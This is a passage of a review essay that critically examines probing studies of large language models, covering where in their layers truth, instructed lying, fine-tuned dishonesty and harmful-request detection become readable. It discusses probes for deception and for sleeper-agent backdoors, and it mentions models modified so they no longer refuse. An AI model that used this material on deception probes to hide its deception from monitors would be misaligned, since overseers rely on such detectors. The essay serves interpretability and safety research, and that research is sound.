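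The control scenarios, where both theories recommend the same act, are the most useful rows of the heatmap for deciding what the direction represents. If the two answers separate as widely there as in Newcomb's problem, the direction tracks the style of argument or the wording of the answers rather than the choice between one box and two.

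## True and false statements, and instructed lying

Statements of fact allow a tighter comparison than the answers in the Qwen3-32B viewer, because changing one word can make a true statement false.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) made layer-by-layer plots of true and false statements well known. Its simplest datasets each follow a template, such as "The city of … is in …" or "The Spanish word … means …". Others negate these statements, join two of them with "and" or "or", or compare numbers. The main models were base models from the LLaMA family, used without a chat template or an assistant that could be honest or dishonest. Marks and Tegmark recorded the activation at the full stop after each statement and plotted the first two principal components at each layer. True and false statements overlapped in the first layers and separated in the early-to-middle ones. Statements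 joined with "and" separated later than simple ones. The model may have to process each half before combining them, but the delay could also occur because longer sentences contain more information to combine at the full stop.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these activations. They asked it to label a statement as true or false in two prompts that differed by one word, which made the statement true in the first and false in the second. They then copied one activation at a time from the first run into the second, a technique called *patching*, and measured how far the label shifted. Apart from copies at the changed word and the last token of the prompt, copies at the full stop after the statement shifted the label most, so the model uses something stored there. But patching copies the whole activation, including any trace of which city the statement named, so it cannot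 show by itself that the model uses information about whether the statement is true.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest one way a model trained only to predict text could come to represent truth. They trained a one-layer transformer on texts in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Recognising a false statement there helps to predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained models were consistent with this pattern, but they do not show that large models learned to represent truth in the same way.

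### Where truth becomes readable, and which modules carry it

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how deep in the model truth becomes readable in 14 small models, two of them instruction-tuned. The statements came in pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both end in a full stop, so AUROC at that token must be exactly 0.5 at layer 0, before any layer has run. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that differed, and the average AUROC at layer 0 across six models was 0.534. A single direction then also seemed to capture nearly everything a full probe could read, because much of what it captured was the word's identity.

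Vicidomini finds the truth direction at a layer by subtracting the activation of each false statement from that of its true partner, then using an SVD to identify the direction along which these differences are largest. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, held-out AUROC peaked between about 36% and 63% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

Instruction tuning did not move the peak, which came at layer 17 of 36 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, and at layer 12 of 26 in both versions of Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma, instruction tuning raised the AUROC of the single direction from 0.777 to 0.876, but raised that of a full probe only from 0.875 to 0.883. Information that the full probe could already read seems to have become more concentrated in one direction. In Qwen, the single direction's AUROC rose by only 0.013, so this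 effect may be specific to Gemma.

Vicidomini also fitted a separate direction to each module's update. At the peak layer, the attention update separated true from false statements better than the MLP update in all 14 models, for instance with an AUROC of 0.845 against 0.734 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Any difference at the shared full stop must have come through attention, but MLPs at earlier tokens may have recalled the fact, so this result does not show that attention computes whether a statement is true.

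After the peak, the MLP updates tend to point towards the false side of the truth direction. When Vicidomini switched off the MLPs in the three layers after the peak, truth became more readable at the end of those layers in all nine models tested, with AUROC rising by 0.019 to 0.211. Removing only the part of an MLP's update that lay along the truth direction raised AUROC by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction changed nothing. The MLPs therefore cancel some of the truth signal directly, but this explains only a small part of the decline.

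The choice of direction can reverse an MLP's apparent role. When Vicidomini fitted the direction to the residual stream just after an MLP had added its update, the update appeared to support truth, but with a direction fitted just before the update, it usually appeared to oppose truth. The stream after the update includes the update itself, so a direction fitted there is biased towards it. The direction also changes from layer to layer, so a claim that a module "writes truth" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer used to fit the direction.

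Truth is also easier to read from the activations when the model can recall the facts involved. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B can complete by itself, the single direction reached 0.938 at layer 16 and a full probe reached 0.989. On CounterFact, where the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of prompts, the single direction reached 0.792 and the full probe 0.854. If truth were said to emerge once the single direction reached 0.8, it would emerge by layer 16 on the common facts but never on CounterFact.

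Vicidomini infers that truth spreads over more dimensions when the model does not know a fact, and claims that within a family of models, the gap between the full probe and the single direction narrows as the models know more. The Gemma results do not support this. The instruction-tuned model completed slightly fewer facts than the base model (34% against 36%), but its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). A simpler explanation is that a model cannot distinguish true from false statements about facts it has not learned. Splitting CounterFact into known and unknown facts would test this better than comparing CounterFact with 45 famous facts.

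### Following a right and a wrong answer through the layers

Another way to compare true and false statements is to give the model a question and supply the answer. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, calls this *forced-completion probing*. One of the 300 questions is which number to dial for an ambulance in the US, with 911 and 999 as the two answers. Marín runs the model on the question alone, with the right answer, and with the wrong answer, and records the last token's activation at every layer. Marín does not describe the four models as instruction-tuned.

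Marín takes five measurements:

| Measurement | LLaMA-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the activations after the right and the wrong answer | Lowest (0.49) at 35% of depth | Lowest (0.51) at 31% |
| Cosine similarity of the shifts that the two answers cause, relative to the question alone | Lowest (0.68) at 35% | Lowest (0.65) at 50% |
| Accuracy of a probe for right or wrong | Highest (0.85) at 35% | Highest (0.82) at 47% |
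| Preference for the right answer after the model has received the wrong one | Lowest (0.08) at 85% | Lowest (0.08) at 91% |
| Share of attention on the words that settle the answer, such as "US" | 0.62 after the right answer, 0.46 after the wrong one | 0.60 and 0.42 |

The second measurement also compares the lengths of the two shifts, which stay within 3% of each other at all depths. Marín concludes that models distinguish right answers from wrong ones by rotating the activation rather than lengthening it. For the fourth measurement, Marín applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate activation, as if it came from the model's last layer, and computes the probability of the right answer as a share of the two answers' combined probability. A value of 0.5 means no preference. The attention measurement gives little information about depth, because the difference was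 significant in nearly every layer.

In the first three measurements, separation is greatest near the middle of the model, in rough agreement with Vicidomini. Marín included neutral questions, where neither answer is factually right, and on these the cosine similarity in LLaMA-2 13B still fell from about 1 to 0.59, about four fifths of the fall on questions that require a fact. Most of the separation therefore comes from giving two different answers, whether or not one of them is wrong.

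Marín interprets the fourth measurement as active suppression of the right answer late in the model. However, after the right answer, the preference for it rises to between 0.77 and 0.90, so in both cases the activation favours the answer the model has just received. A trace of that answer in the residual stream would produce the same pattern without suppression. Marín acknowledges a resemblance to confirmation bias, which fits this explanation better than the paper's title does.

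At layer 0, the shifts caused by the two answers are practically identical, with a cosine of 1.00 and equal lengths. Two different answer tokens should have different embeddings, so in most pairs the recorded token may have been one that both answers shared. It is therefore unclear what the comparison at later layers measures.

In the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, all five measurements were at chance, and Marín suggests that the ability to process facts appears between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. The probe result for this model comes from a single valid layer, which may indicate a technical fault. Vicidomini distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.705 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a later model a third of the size, so Marín's threshold is unlikely to apply generally.

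### Whether a truth direction carries over to other tasks

If a direction represents truth, it should work on statements unlike those used to find it, and negated statements are an early test of this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's direction from affirmative statements scored an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A score near 0 means that the direction ranks the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. The direction may have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. Combining the directions from affirmative and negated statements raised the score on negated ones to 0.954, so a more general truth direction existed, but it could not be found from affirmative statements alone.

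*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) extends this objection. Its probes predict whether a model's answer is correct, and probes from different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions. Neither training on a mixture of the other tasks nor searching for the best combination of their probes solved the problem. The activations clustered mainly by task and differed much less between correct and incorrect answers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found the same in five models, using difference-in-means directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. No pair of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10.

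A direction can transfer to a new task even if it has a small cosine similarity with that task's own direction. Suppose the directions for two tasks share a component of length 1, and each also has a task-specific component of length 3. Their cosine similarity is 1/10. If we project the second task's activations on the first task's direction, the averages for correct and incorrect answers are about 0.32 apart. If the standard deviation within each group along that direction is 0.1, AUROC is about 0.99. If it is 1, AUROC is about 0.59. Accuracy on the new task is therefore better evidence of transfer than the angle between the directions.

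Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, measured this accuracy and proposed a remedy. They argue that an activation at one layer is full of information about the wording, which a probe learns instead of correctness. They therefore use the *displacement* between consecutive layers,

h(l) − h(l−1) = a(l) + m(l)

which is the sum of the attention and MLP updates of layer l. They first tried simple summaries, such as the length of the displacement or how sharply the path turns, but none worked consistently across datasets. They then trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. It reads the displacements of the first token through all the layers, then those of the second token, and so on. A question and answer of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model thus become a sequence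 of 1,600 vectors. At the end, the LSTM outputs the probability that the supplied answer is correct.

In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on eight others. The LSTM transferred better on average than a linear probe on the middle layer, whichever dataset they trained it on. For three of the datasets, they also trained the same LSTM on ordinary activations, and the average accuracies on the other datasets were:

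| Trained on | Linear probe, middle layer | LSTM on activations | LSTM on displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions with a supplied fact) | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Using displacements helped only on OpenBookQA. On average over the three rows, replacing the linear probe with an LSTM on activations gains 7.8 points, and using displacements instead of activations gains another 0.8. The small second gain is unsurprising because the two sequences contain almost the same information. A network can subtract consecutive activations to obtain the displacements, or add up the displacements to recover everything in the activations except the embedding h(0). The displacements also depend on the wording, so subtracting does not remove its effect.

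BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, accounts for much of the displacement method's gain over linear probes. Without it, the gain falls from 8.8 points to 4.2. The LSTM trained on the displacements of ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the linear probe scored 55.5%. An LSTM trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%, so it is hard to attribute the 96.9% to a general signal of correctness that transfers between datasets.

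The reply is better supported on depth. When Damirchi and colleagues gave the ARC-Challenge classifier every token but only the middle layer, its average on other datasets fell to 70.4%, the same as the linear probe's. With all the layers but only the final token, it reached 73.7%. A different network that ignored the order of the displacements reached 73.2%. Information that helps with transfer is therefore spread over many layers and tokens, and a search for a single layer where truth emerges would miss some of it. But these results don't show which layers the LSTM relies on. Its labels are also answers to benchmark questions, so the results don't show what happens when a model could answer correctly but gives a different answer.

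However, probes do transfer between similar tasks. A linear probe trained on ARC-Challenge scored 80.1% on ARC-Easy. Vicidomini found separate truth directions for different kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and the pattern of angles between them was similar across all 14 models. Truth may be better described by a family of related directions than by one universal direction or a set of unrelated ones.

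### Telling the model to lie

Instruction-tuned models can be told to lie, so researchers can separate the truth of a statement from the model's answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements to label "True" or "False" under three prompts. The first prompt describes an honest assistant and asks for a correct assessment, and the second is neutral. The third describes a dishonest assistant that must always deceive, and asks for an incorrect assessment.

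On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the truthful prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma's fell from 98% to 16%. On negated statements, accuracy fell only to 32% for Llama and 44% for Gemma, so both models often failed to lie. Other models hardly lied at all, such as Mistral-7B, which still labelled 92% of affirmative statements correctly when told to deceive. The paper nevertheless describes all the models as readily following the instruction.

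Long and colleagues recorded the last token before the answer, trained a probe at each layer to predict the label that the prompt called for, and tested each probe on topics left out of its training data. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma under all three prompts. When they tested the probes on statements joined with "and" or "or" and on more varied claims, Llama's peak moved to layer 16. This loosely agrees with the finding that complex statements separate at later layers in base models. In PCA plots of the city statements, true and false statements began to separate at layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. In the more varied datasets, they overlapped at every layer, so whether truth appears to emerge in a plot could depend on the choice of statements alone.

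Under the deceptive prompt, the required label is the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained within that condition can predict that label equally well from a representation of truth or of the coming answer. These results therefore do not establish Long and colleagues' conclusion that the model preserves the truth while it lies.

To separate the two, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let k be 1 for the truthful prompt and −1 for the deceptive one. An obedient model answers "True" when kt = 1. The average activation of each of the four groups can be written exactly as

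m + k·u + t·v + kt·w

where m is the overall average, u reflects the instruction, v the truth of the statement and w the required answer. From false to true statements, the difference-in-means direction is 2(v + w) under the truthful prompt and 2(v − w) under the deceptive one. A probe trained on one prompt alone cannot say how much of its direction is v and how much is w. Comparing the prompts can. If v and w are perpendicular and v is twice as long, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If w is twice as long, it is −0.6, and a truth probe from the truthful prompt would tend to rank true and false statements backwards when the model lies.

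Yang and colleagues made this comparison in the same Llama model. The turn they found in the direction from false to true statements would be consistent with truth dominating at first and the required answer becoming more prominent later. It also means that the truth and the lie can emerge at different layers at the same token.

Long and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, to locate the effect of the instruction. They averaged the features over all statements under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 and were farthest apart at layer 16. In Gemma, they were farthest apart at layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

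This measurement mainly captures u. If half the statements are true, averaging cancels v and w in the activations, though not always exactly in SAE features, which are not a linear function of the activations. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues call such features deception-associated, but the word "dishonest" in the prompt could activate them too. A useful control would be to ask the model to swap the labels "True" and "False" as part of a harmless code, so that it gives the same reversed answers without any mention of lying. Long and colleagues also did not test an intervention, so their suggestion that later layers turn a preserved truth into a false answer remains untested.

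### From a false answer to an intention to deceive

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the right information, because a prompt tells it to, or because deceiving someone serves a goal of its own. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) distinguishes *strategic deception*, where a model represents the truth and suppresses it for a purpose, from *synthetic dishonesty*, where developers train it to produce wrong answers. Zolfaghari studies synthetic dishonesty, which doesn't involve an intention to deceive.

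In the experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes on the activations to tell the copies apart. For four of the models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 between layers 1 and 3. It would be naive to conclude from this that dishonesty emerges in those layers, long before the layers where the other studies find a representation of truth.

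The probes may be detecting the effects of fine-tuning in general rather than dishonesty, since any fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated these with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1. The direction separating the control copies was nearly perpendicular to the one separating honest from dishonest copies, so the two probes did not rely on the same difference. But this does not show that the honest-dishonest probe detects dishonesty, because each pair of fine-tuned copies may differ along its own direction.

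The probes also transferred well from TruthfulQA to questions on school and university subjects, with an AUROC above 0.99 in the same four models. This transfer is weak evidence, since a probe that detects the copy should work on any questions. But when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. It is hard to see why a direction would still work after a change of subject but not after a change of wording. Until someone explains this, neither result is much evidence about honesty. Steering along the direction gave no reliable evidence that it affects the models' answers.

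Zolfaghari also cites probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. Developers had trained these models to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared. This is closer to deception than giving a false answer on instruction, but people had still deliberately trained the models to do it. To show that a probe detects intention, researchers would need to compare lies a model tells for its own ends with honest mistakes and with false answers given on request, keeping the statements and answers the same.

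## Harmful and harmless requests before and after instruction tuning

Instruction-tuned models refuse many harmful requests that a base model would continue as text. Tuning may have taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or the base model might already represent the difference without acting on it, since it was trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and fraud. Researchers can investigate this by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and testing whether a probe separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in each.

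### Separability in base and tuned models

Llorente-Saguer (2026) made this comparison in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, using models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. For each family, the study used a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a copy of the tuned model modified so that it no longer refuses. The 12 models have 16 to 26 layers and at most 1.3 billion parameters.

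Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction at each layer to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer then used another 50 prompts of each kind to choose the layer with the highest AUROC. The final test used 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, including some from three collections not used for fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied harmful requests, and XSTest supplied harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

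Base models have no chat template, so their prompts do not end in a shared token. Llorente-Saguer therefore used raw prompts and combined the activations at their tokens by *max-pooling*, which takes the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens. If the first entry is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7 at the three tokens of a prompt, the pooled vector starts with 1.5. As with averaging over tokens, two groups of prompts can then differ even at layer 0.

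The study fitted the usual difference-in-means direction and also a direction w optimised for AUROC. AUROC changes in jumps as w turns, because w ranks each harmful–harmless pair either correctly or not, so an optimiser cannot follow its slope. Llorente-Saguer replaced it with a smooth approximation,

U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(w·x₁ − w·x₂)

where x₁ is the pooled vector of the harmful prompt, x₂ that of the harmless one, and σ a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The optimiser starts from the difference-in-means direction and turns w to increase U.

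With the optimised direction, AUROC on the test prompts was high in every model:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed how well a linear readout can separate harmful from harmless prompts. The average separability score is 0.981 for the four base models, 0.984 for the four tuned ones, and 0.982 for all 12 models. In Qwen3.5, separability fell slightly after tuning. Removing refusal also made little difference: Llorente-Saguer gives the change as at most 0.003, although the per-model results differ by up to 0.007.

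An AUROC of 0.982 still leaves some overlap between harmful and harmless prompts. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the optimised directions caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average. The difference-in-means directions caught 70.6%, although their average AUROC was only 0.007 lower. Llorente-Saguer takes this as a reason to report both measures. A detection rate well below the AUROC is roughly what one would expect if the scores of the two groups formed bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.982 would then put their centres about three standard deviations apart, and a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 74% of harmful prompts. The detection rate is also less certain than the AUROC, because 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight. For the Qwen2.5 model without refusal, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 45.5%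 to 84.0%.

### Using the base model's direction in the tuned model

The base and tuned versions of each model had separately fitted directions, so high AUROC in both does not show that they represent harm in the same way. Llorente-Saguer therefore scored each tuned model's activations using the difference-in-means direction from the same layer of its base model.

| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC in the tuned model: base direction / own direction | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms: base direction / own direction |
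|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 59.7% / 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 81.5% / 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 75.4% / 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 17.5% / 75.1% |

In three of the four families, the base model's direction separates harmful from harmless requests almost as well as the tuned model's own. This is good evidence that the tuned models inherited the separation, since the base direction was fitted without any of their activations. The result also held in larger Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, where the base directions came within 0.018 AUROC of the tuned models' own.

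Gemma-3 is the exception. Its direction turned by 73°, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75.1% to 17.5%, so a detector built for the base model would have missed most harmful requests. The tuned model still separates harmful from harmless prompts well along its own direction. Llorente-Saguer leaves open why Gemma-3 differs from the other families.

The change was less complete than the 73° angle suggests. Two random directions in Gemma-3's 1,152 dimensions would almost always be within a few degrees of 90°. If the tuned model's activations scattered equally in every direction, a 73° turn would preserve only 29% of the gap between the group averages, and AUROC would fall from 0.979 to about 0.72. AUROC fell only to 0.922, so the activations must scatter less along the base direction than along the tuned model's own. Some of the rotation in every family could come from estimating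 a direction with only 100 examples per group. Measuring the angle between two directions fitted to different prompts in the same model would help estimate how much.

### One model, several best layers

In Qwen3.5, the layer with the best validation score was layer 10 in the base model and layer 22 in the tuned one. This does not establish that tuning moved the representation of harm 12 layers deeper, because the tuned model's own difference-in-means direction scored 0.987 on the test prompts at layer 10 and only 0.964 at layer 22. The validation set contained just 100 prompts from the two collections used for fitting. If many layers separate such prompts almost perfectly, one or two prompts can determine which layer scores best.

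The best layer also depends on how the researcher turns a prompt into one vector. Llorente-Saguer repeated the selection in the four tuned models with and without the chat template, using either max-pooling or the last token alone:

| Tuned model | Number of layers | Max-pooling, raw prompt | Max-pooling, chat template | Last token, raw prompt | Last token, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
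| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 22 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 19 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

In the same Qwen2.5 model, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests has been located either halfway through the layers or almost at the end. Reading activations at the last token of the chat template worked best, detecting an average of 90.8% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 69.3% at the last token of the raw prompt. This could be because the model begins its answer at the template's last token.

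The choice of score can also change an entire layer profile, as it does in Qwen2.5. With max-pooled raw prompts, the difference-in-means and optimised directions both scored below 0.80 AUROC across layers 2 to 20 in all three versions of the model. In the other families, they stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. Llorente-Saguer also tested an *angular readout*, which scales each pooled activation to length 1 and measures its angle to a fitted direction. In Qwen2.5, this readout stayed above 0.95 across the same layers.

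Ranking prompts by their angle to a direction reverses the order given by cosine similarity. The angular readout is therefore equivalent to a projection of activations scaled to the same length, and differences in length could explain why the ordinary projections did so badly. Suppose harmless prompts have an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with a direction and harmful ones 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. Ranking by angle separates the groups almost perfectly. If the activations' lengths also vary, for reasons unrelated to harm, with a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, the AUROC of the ordinary projection is only about 0.65.

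The ICLR Blogposts study found very long first-token vectors in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Vectors like these could be one source of such variation, since the drop in Qwen2.5 covers a similar range of layers. Max-pooling includes the first token, so a single long vector could determine many entries of the pooled activation. Repeating the measurement without that token would test this explanation.

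The direction of harm also depends on the pooling method. Llorente-Saguer placed the prompts in the chat template and compared the direction from max-pooled activations with the direction from the last token, at the same layer of the same model. The angle between them averaged about 73°, ranging from 63° in Gemma-3 to 78° in Qwen2.5. The two directions had average AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991 on the activations they were fitted to, and between 0.91 and 0.99 on each other's.

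Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the stored activations and fitted a new readout to what remained. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token but changed by no more than 0.02 for max-pooled activations. The paper concludes that each pooling method concentrates the signal in essentially one direction, and that the direction differs between methods. The drop at the last token is weak evidence of concentration, because removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two groups' averages coincide on the fitting prompts. This leaves little for a linear readout to use, however the data are arranged. The max-pooling result is more informative because it confirms that a probe can detect harm in max-pooled activations without the last-token direction.

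Max-pooling can itself create differences between groups. The largest of 20 random values tends to be higher than the largest of 10 (on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.54). If harmful prompts were longer, their length alone would raise many entries of their pooled vectors, and the difference-in-means direction would partly measure length. Using only the last token's activations avoids this effect. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges being unable to determine from the measurements whether the two directions reflect the same feature or separate ones.

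The onset layer therefore depends on the readout as well as the model. For max-pooled prompts in Qwen2.5, an angle-based score separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 2 or earlier, while an ordinary projection of the same activations does so reliably only after layer 20. Onset layers in a base model and its tuned version can be compared only if the pooling, score and threshold are the same for both.

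### Clusters can move apart without becoming easier to separate

Other researchers have found that tuning changes the geometry considerably. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They averaged the output of each MLP module over a stretch of tokens that starts at the end of the prompt. For each prompt and layer they then computed

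τ = (distance to the unsafe average) − (distance to the safe average)

A prompt close to the safe average has a positive τ, and one close to the unsafe average has a negative τ. The difference in average τ between safe and unsafe prompts measures how far apart the clusters are, and it was larger in the chat models, especially in the deeper layers.

Jain and colleagues found the same effect in small transformers they trained on an artificial language, where stronger safety training produced a wider gap. The gap also widened when they added a larger share of the weight change from safety training to a model, which is good evidence that safety training causes the clusters to move apart. This change acted mostly on unsafe inputs and had little effect on safe ones.

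The results of Jain and colleagues may seem to contradict Llorente-Saguer's, but distance and separability can change independently, as they did in the Qwen3-32B viewer. Suppose the safe and unsafe averages are 1 unit apart in a base model, and each activation lies about 10 units from its group's average, scattered equally over 4,096 dimensions. Along the line between the averages, the standard deviation is 10/√4096, or about 0.16, so the averages are more than six standard deviations apart and AUROC is practically 1. A typical safe prompt has

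τ = √(10² + 1²) − 10 ≈ 0.05

and a typical unsafe one −0.05. If tuning moves the averages to 5 units apart without changing the scatter, τ becomes about 1.18 and −1.18. The gap has grown 24-fold, while AUROC has had no room to rise. A plot of τ against layer number would suggest that tuning created the distinction, although a probe could already read it perfectly in the base model.

This example shows that the findings are compatible, but it doesn't show that the Llama models work this way. Jain and colleagues did not report probe accuracy alongside τ in their main results, and Llorente-Saguer did not measure the distance between the averages. The two studies also looked at different parts of the model. Jain and colleagues measured the updates of MLP modules, which could add to a gap that already exists in the residual stream. Their average can also include answer tokens, so some of the gap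 in a chat model may come from the difference between starting a refusal and starting to help. Measuring AUROC, distance and the spread within each group on the same activations of a base–tuned pair would show whether the example applies to that pair.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) claim that instruction tuning also moves safety information towards later layers. At several layers, they trained classifiers, each with two flat boundaries, for the 14 harm categories of the BeaverTails dataset. They then calculated the rank correlation between layer number and average accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rises from each tested layer to the next. It was 0.93 in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, 0.66 in Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct and −0.21 in the Qwen3.5-9B base model.

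The evidence for this is weak. The clearest trend comes from Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which was not compared with its base model. For Qwen3.5-9B, both versions were tested, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the two correlations are only about 1.6 standard errors apart. Within a model, accuracy varied by only about 3 percentage points between layers, so even a real trend would mean that accuracy is slightly higher in later layers, not that harm first becomes readable there.

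Uehara and colleagues also report accuracy by category at layer 32 of Qwen3.5-9B. When they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, the base and tuned models were within one point of each other in seven of the twelve categories with results for both. In the other five, which include violence and self-harm, the tuned model was 5 to 16 points better. The seven categories come first alphabetically, from child abuse to misinformation, and the five come last, from non-violent unethical behaviour to violence. Tuning may help with some kinds of harm and not others, but it is hard to see why its effect would follow alphabetical order, so the researchers may have processed the later categories differently.

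### Following a harm direction through training

Comparing only the base and final models leaves out the training stages in between. In a technical report for the MARS research programme, Maruyama and Pace followed harm directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. The checkpoints run from the untrained network to the base model, followed by three versions from further training. The first comes after *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second comes after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. The third is the final Instruct model.

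Maruyama and Pace computed the difference-in-means direction from harmless Alpaca prompts to harmful prompts at layer 15 for each of seven kinds of harm from BeaverTails. They then compared the directions at every pair of checkpoints using cosine similarity. Directions within the same phase of training were similar. The largest single shift came at the start of tuning, between the base model and the SFT model, and the directions changed little afterwards. This agrees with Jain and colleagues that tuning alters the geometry.

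The shift was nearly the same for all seven kinds of harm, so Maruyama and Pace attribute it to a general change in the model's representations. If they are right, the direction for an unrelated distinction, such as physics versus history, should turn by a similar amount at the same point. They also found a change more specific to harm, in which the directions for privacy violations and hate speech moved closer to the general harm direction during SFT, although the categories remained distinct.

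Maruyama and Pace took all of these measurements at layer 15, which they chose because it gave the highest AUROC for general harm in the final Instruct model. The measurements therefore cannot show whether the best layer moved during training, and this choice of layer may favour the later checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace also added directions from late in pretraining to the Instruct model's activations. This changed its refusal rate modestly in the expected way, while directions from after tuning had a much stronger effect. Tuning may therefore have built refusal partly on a distinction that the model had already learned.

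### Whether the probes detect harm or wording

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, as did Maruyama and Pace, so a probe can succeed by recognising the collection. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, but almost no Alpaca prompts ended in punctuation. A classifier using only this feature reached an AUROC above 0.99, better than the average of the directions fitted to the activations. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from all prompts before recording the activations, so the full stop itself cannot explain the results.

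The two sets of prompts may also differ in something broad that strongly affects the activations, such as length, format or topic. A random direction scored between 0.54 and 0.74 in the 12 models, after Llorente-Saguer chose whichever sign gave the higher score. It would usually score below 0.55 if the prompts differed along only one direction and the activations scattered equally in all directions.

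Texts on different topics can be linearly separable in a model's activations even without safety training. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, fitted linear classifiers to the last-token activations of scientific abstracts in 11 models. Even in the smallest GPT-2, accuracy on pairs of fields such as physics and biology averaged 96.7% at the final layer. Harmful requests are often about different topics from harmless ones, so a probe might separate them by topic.

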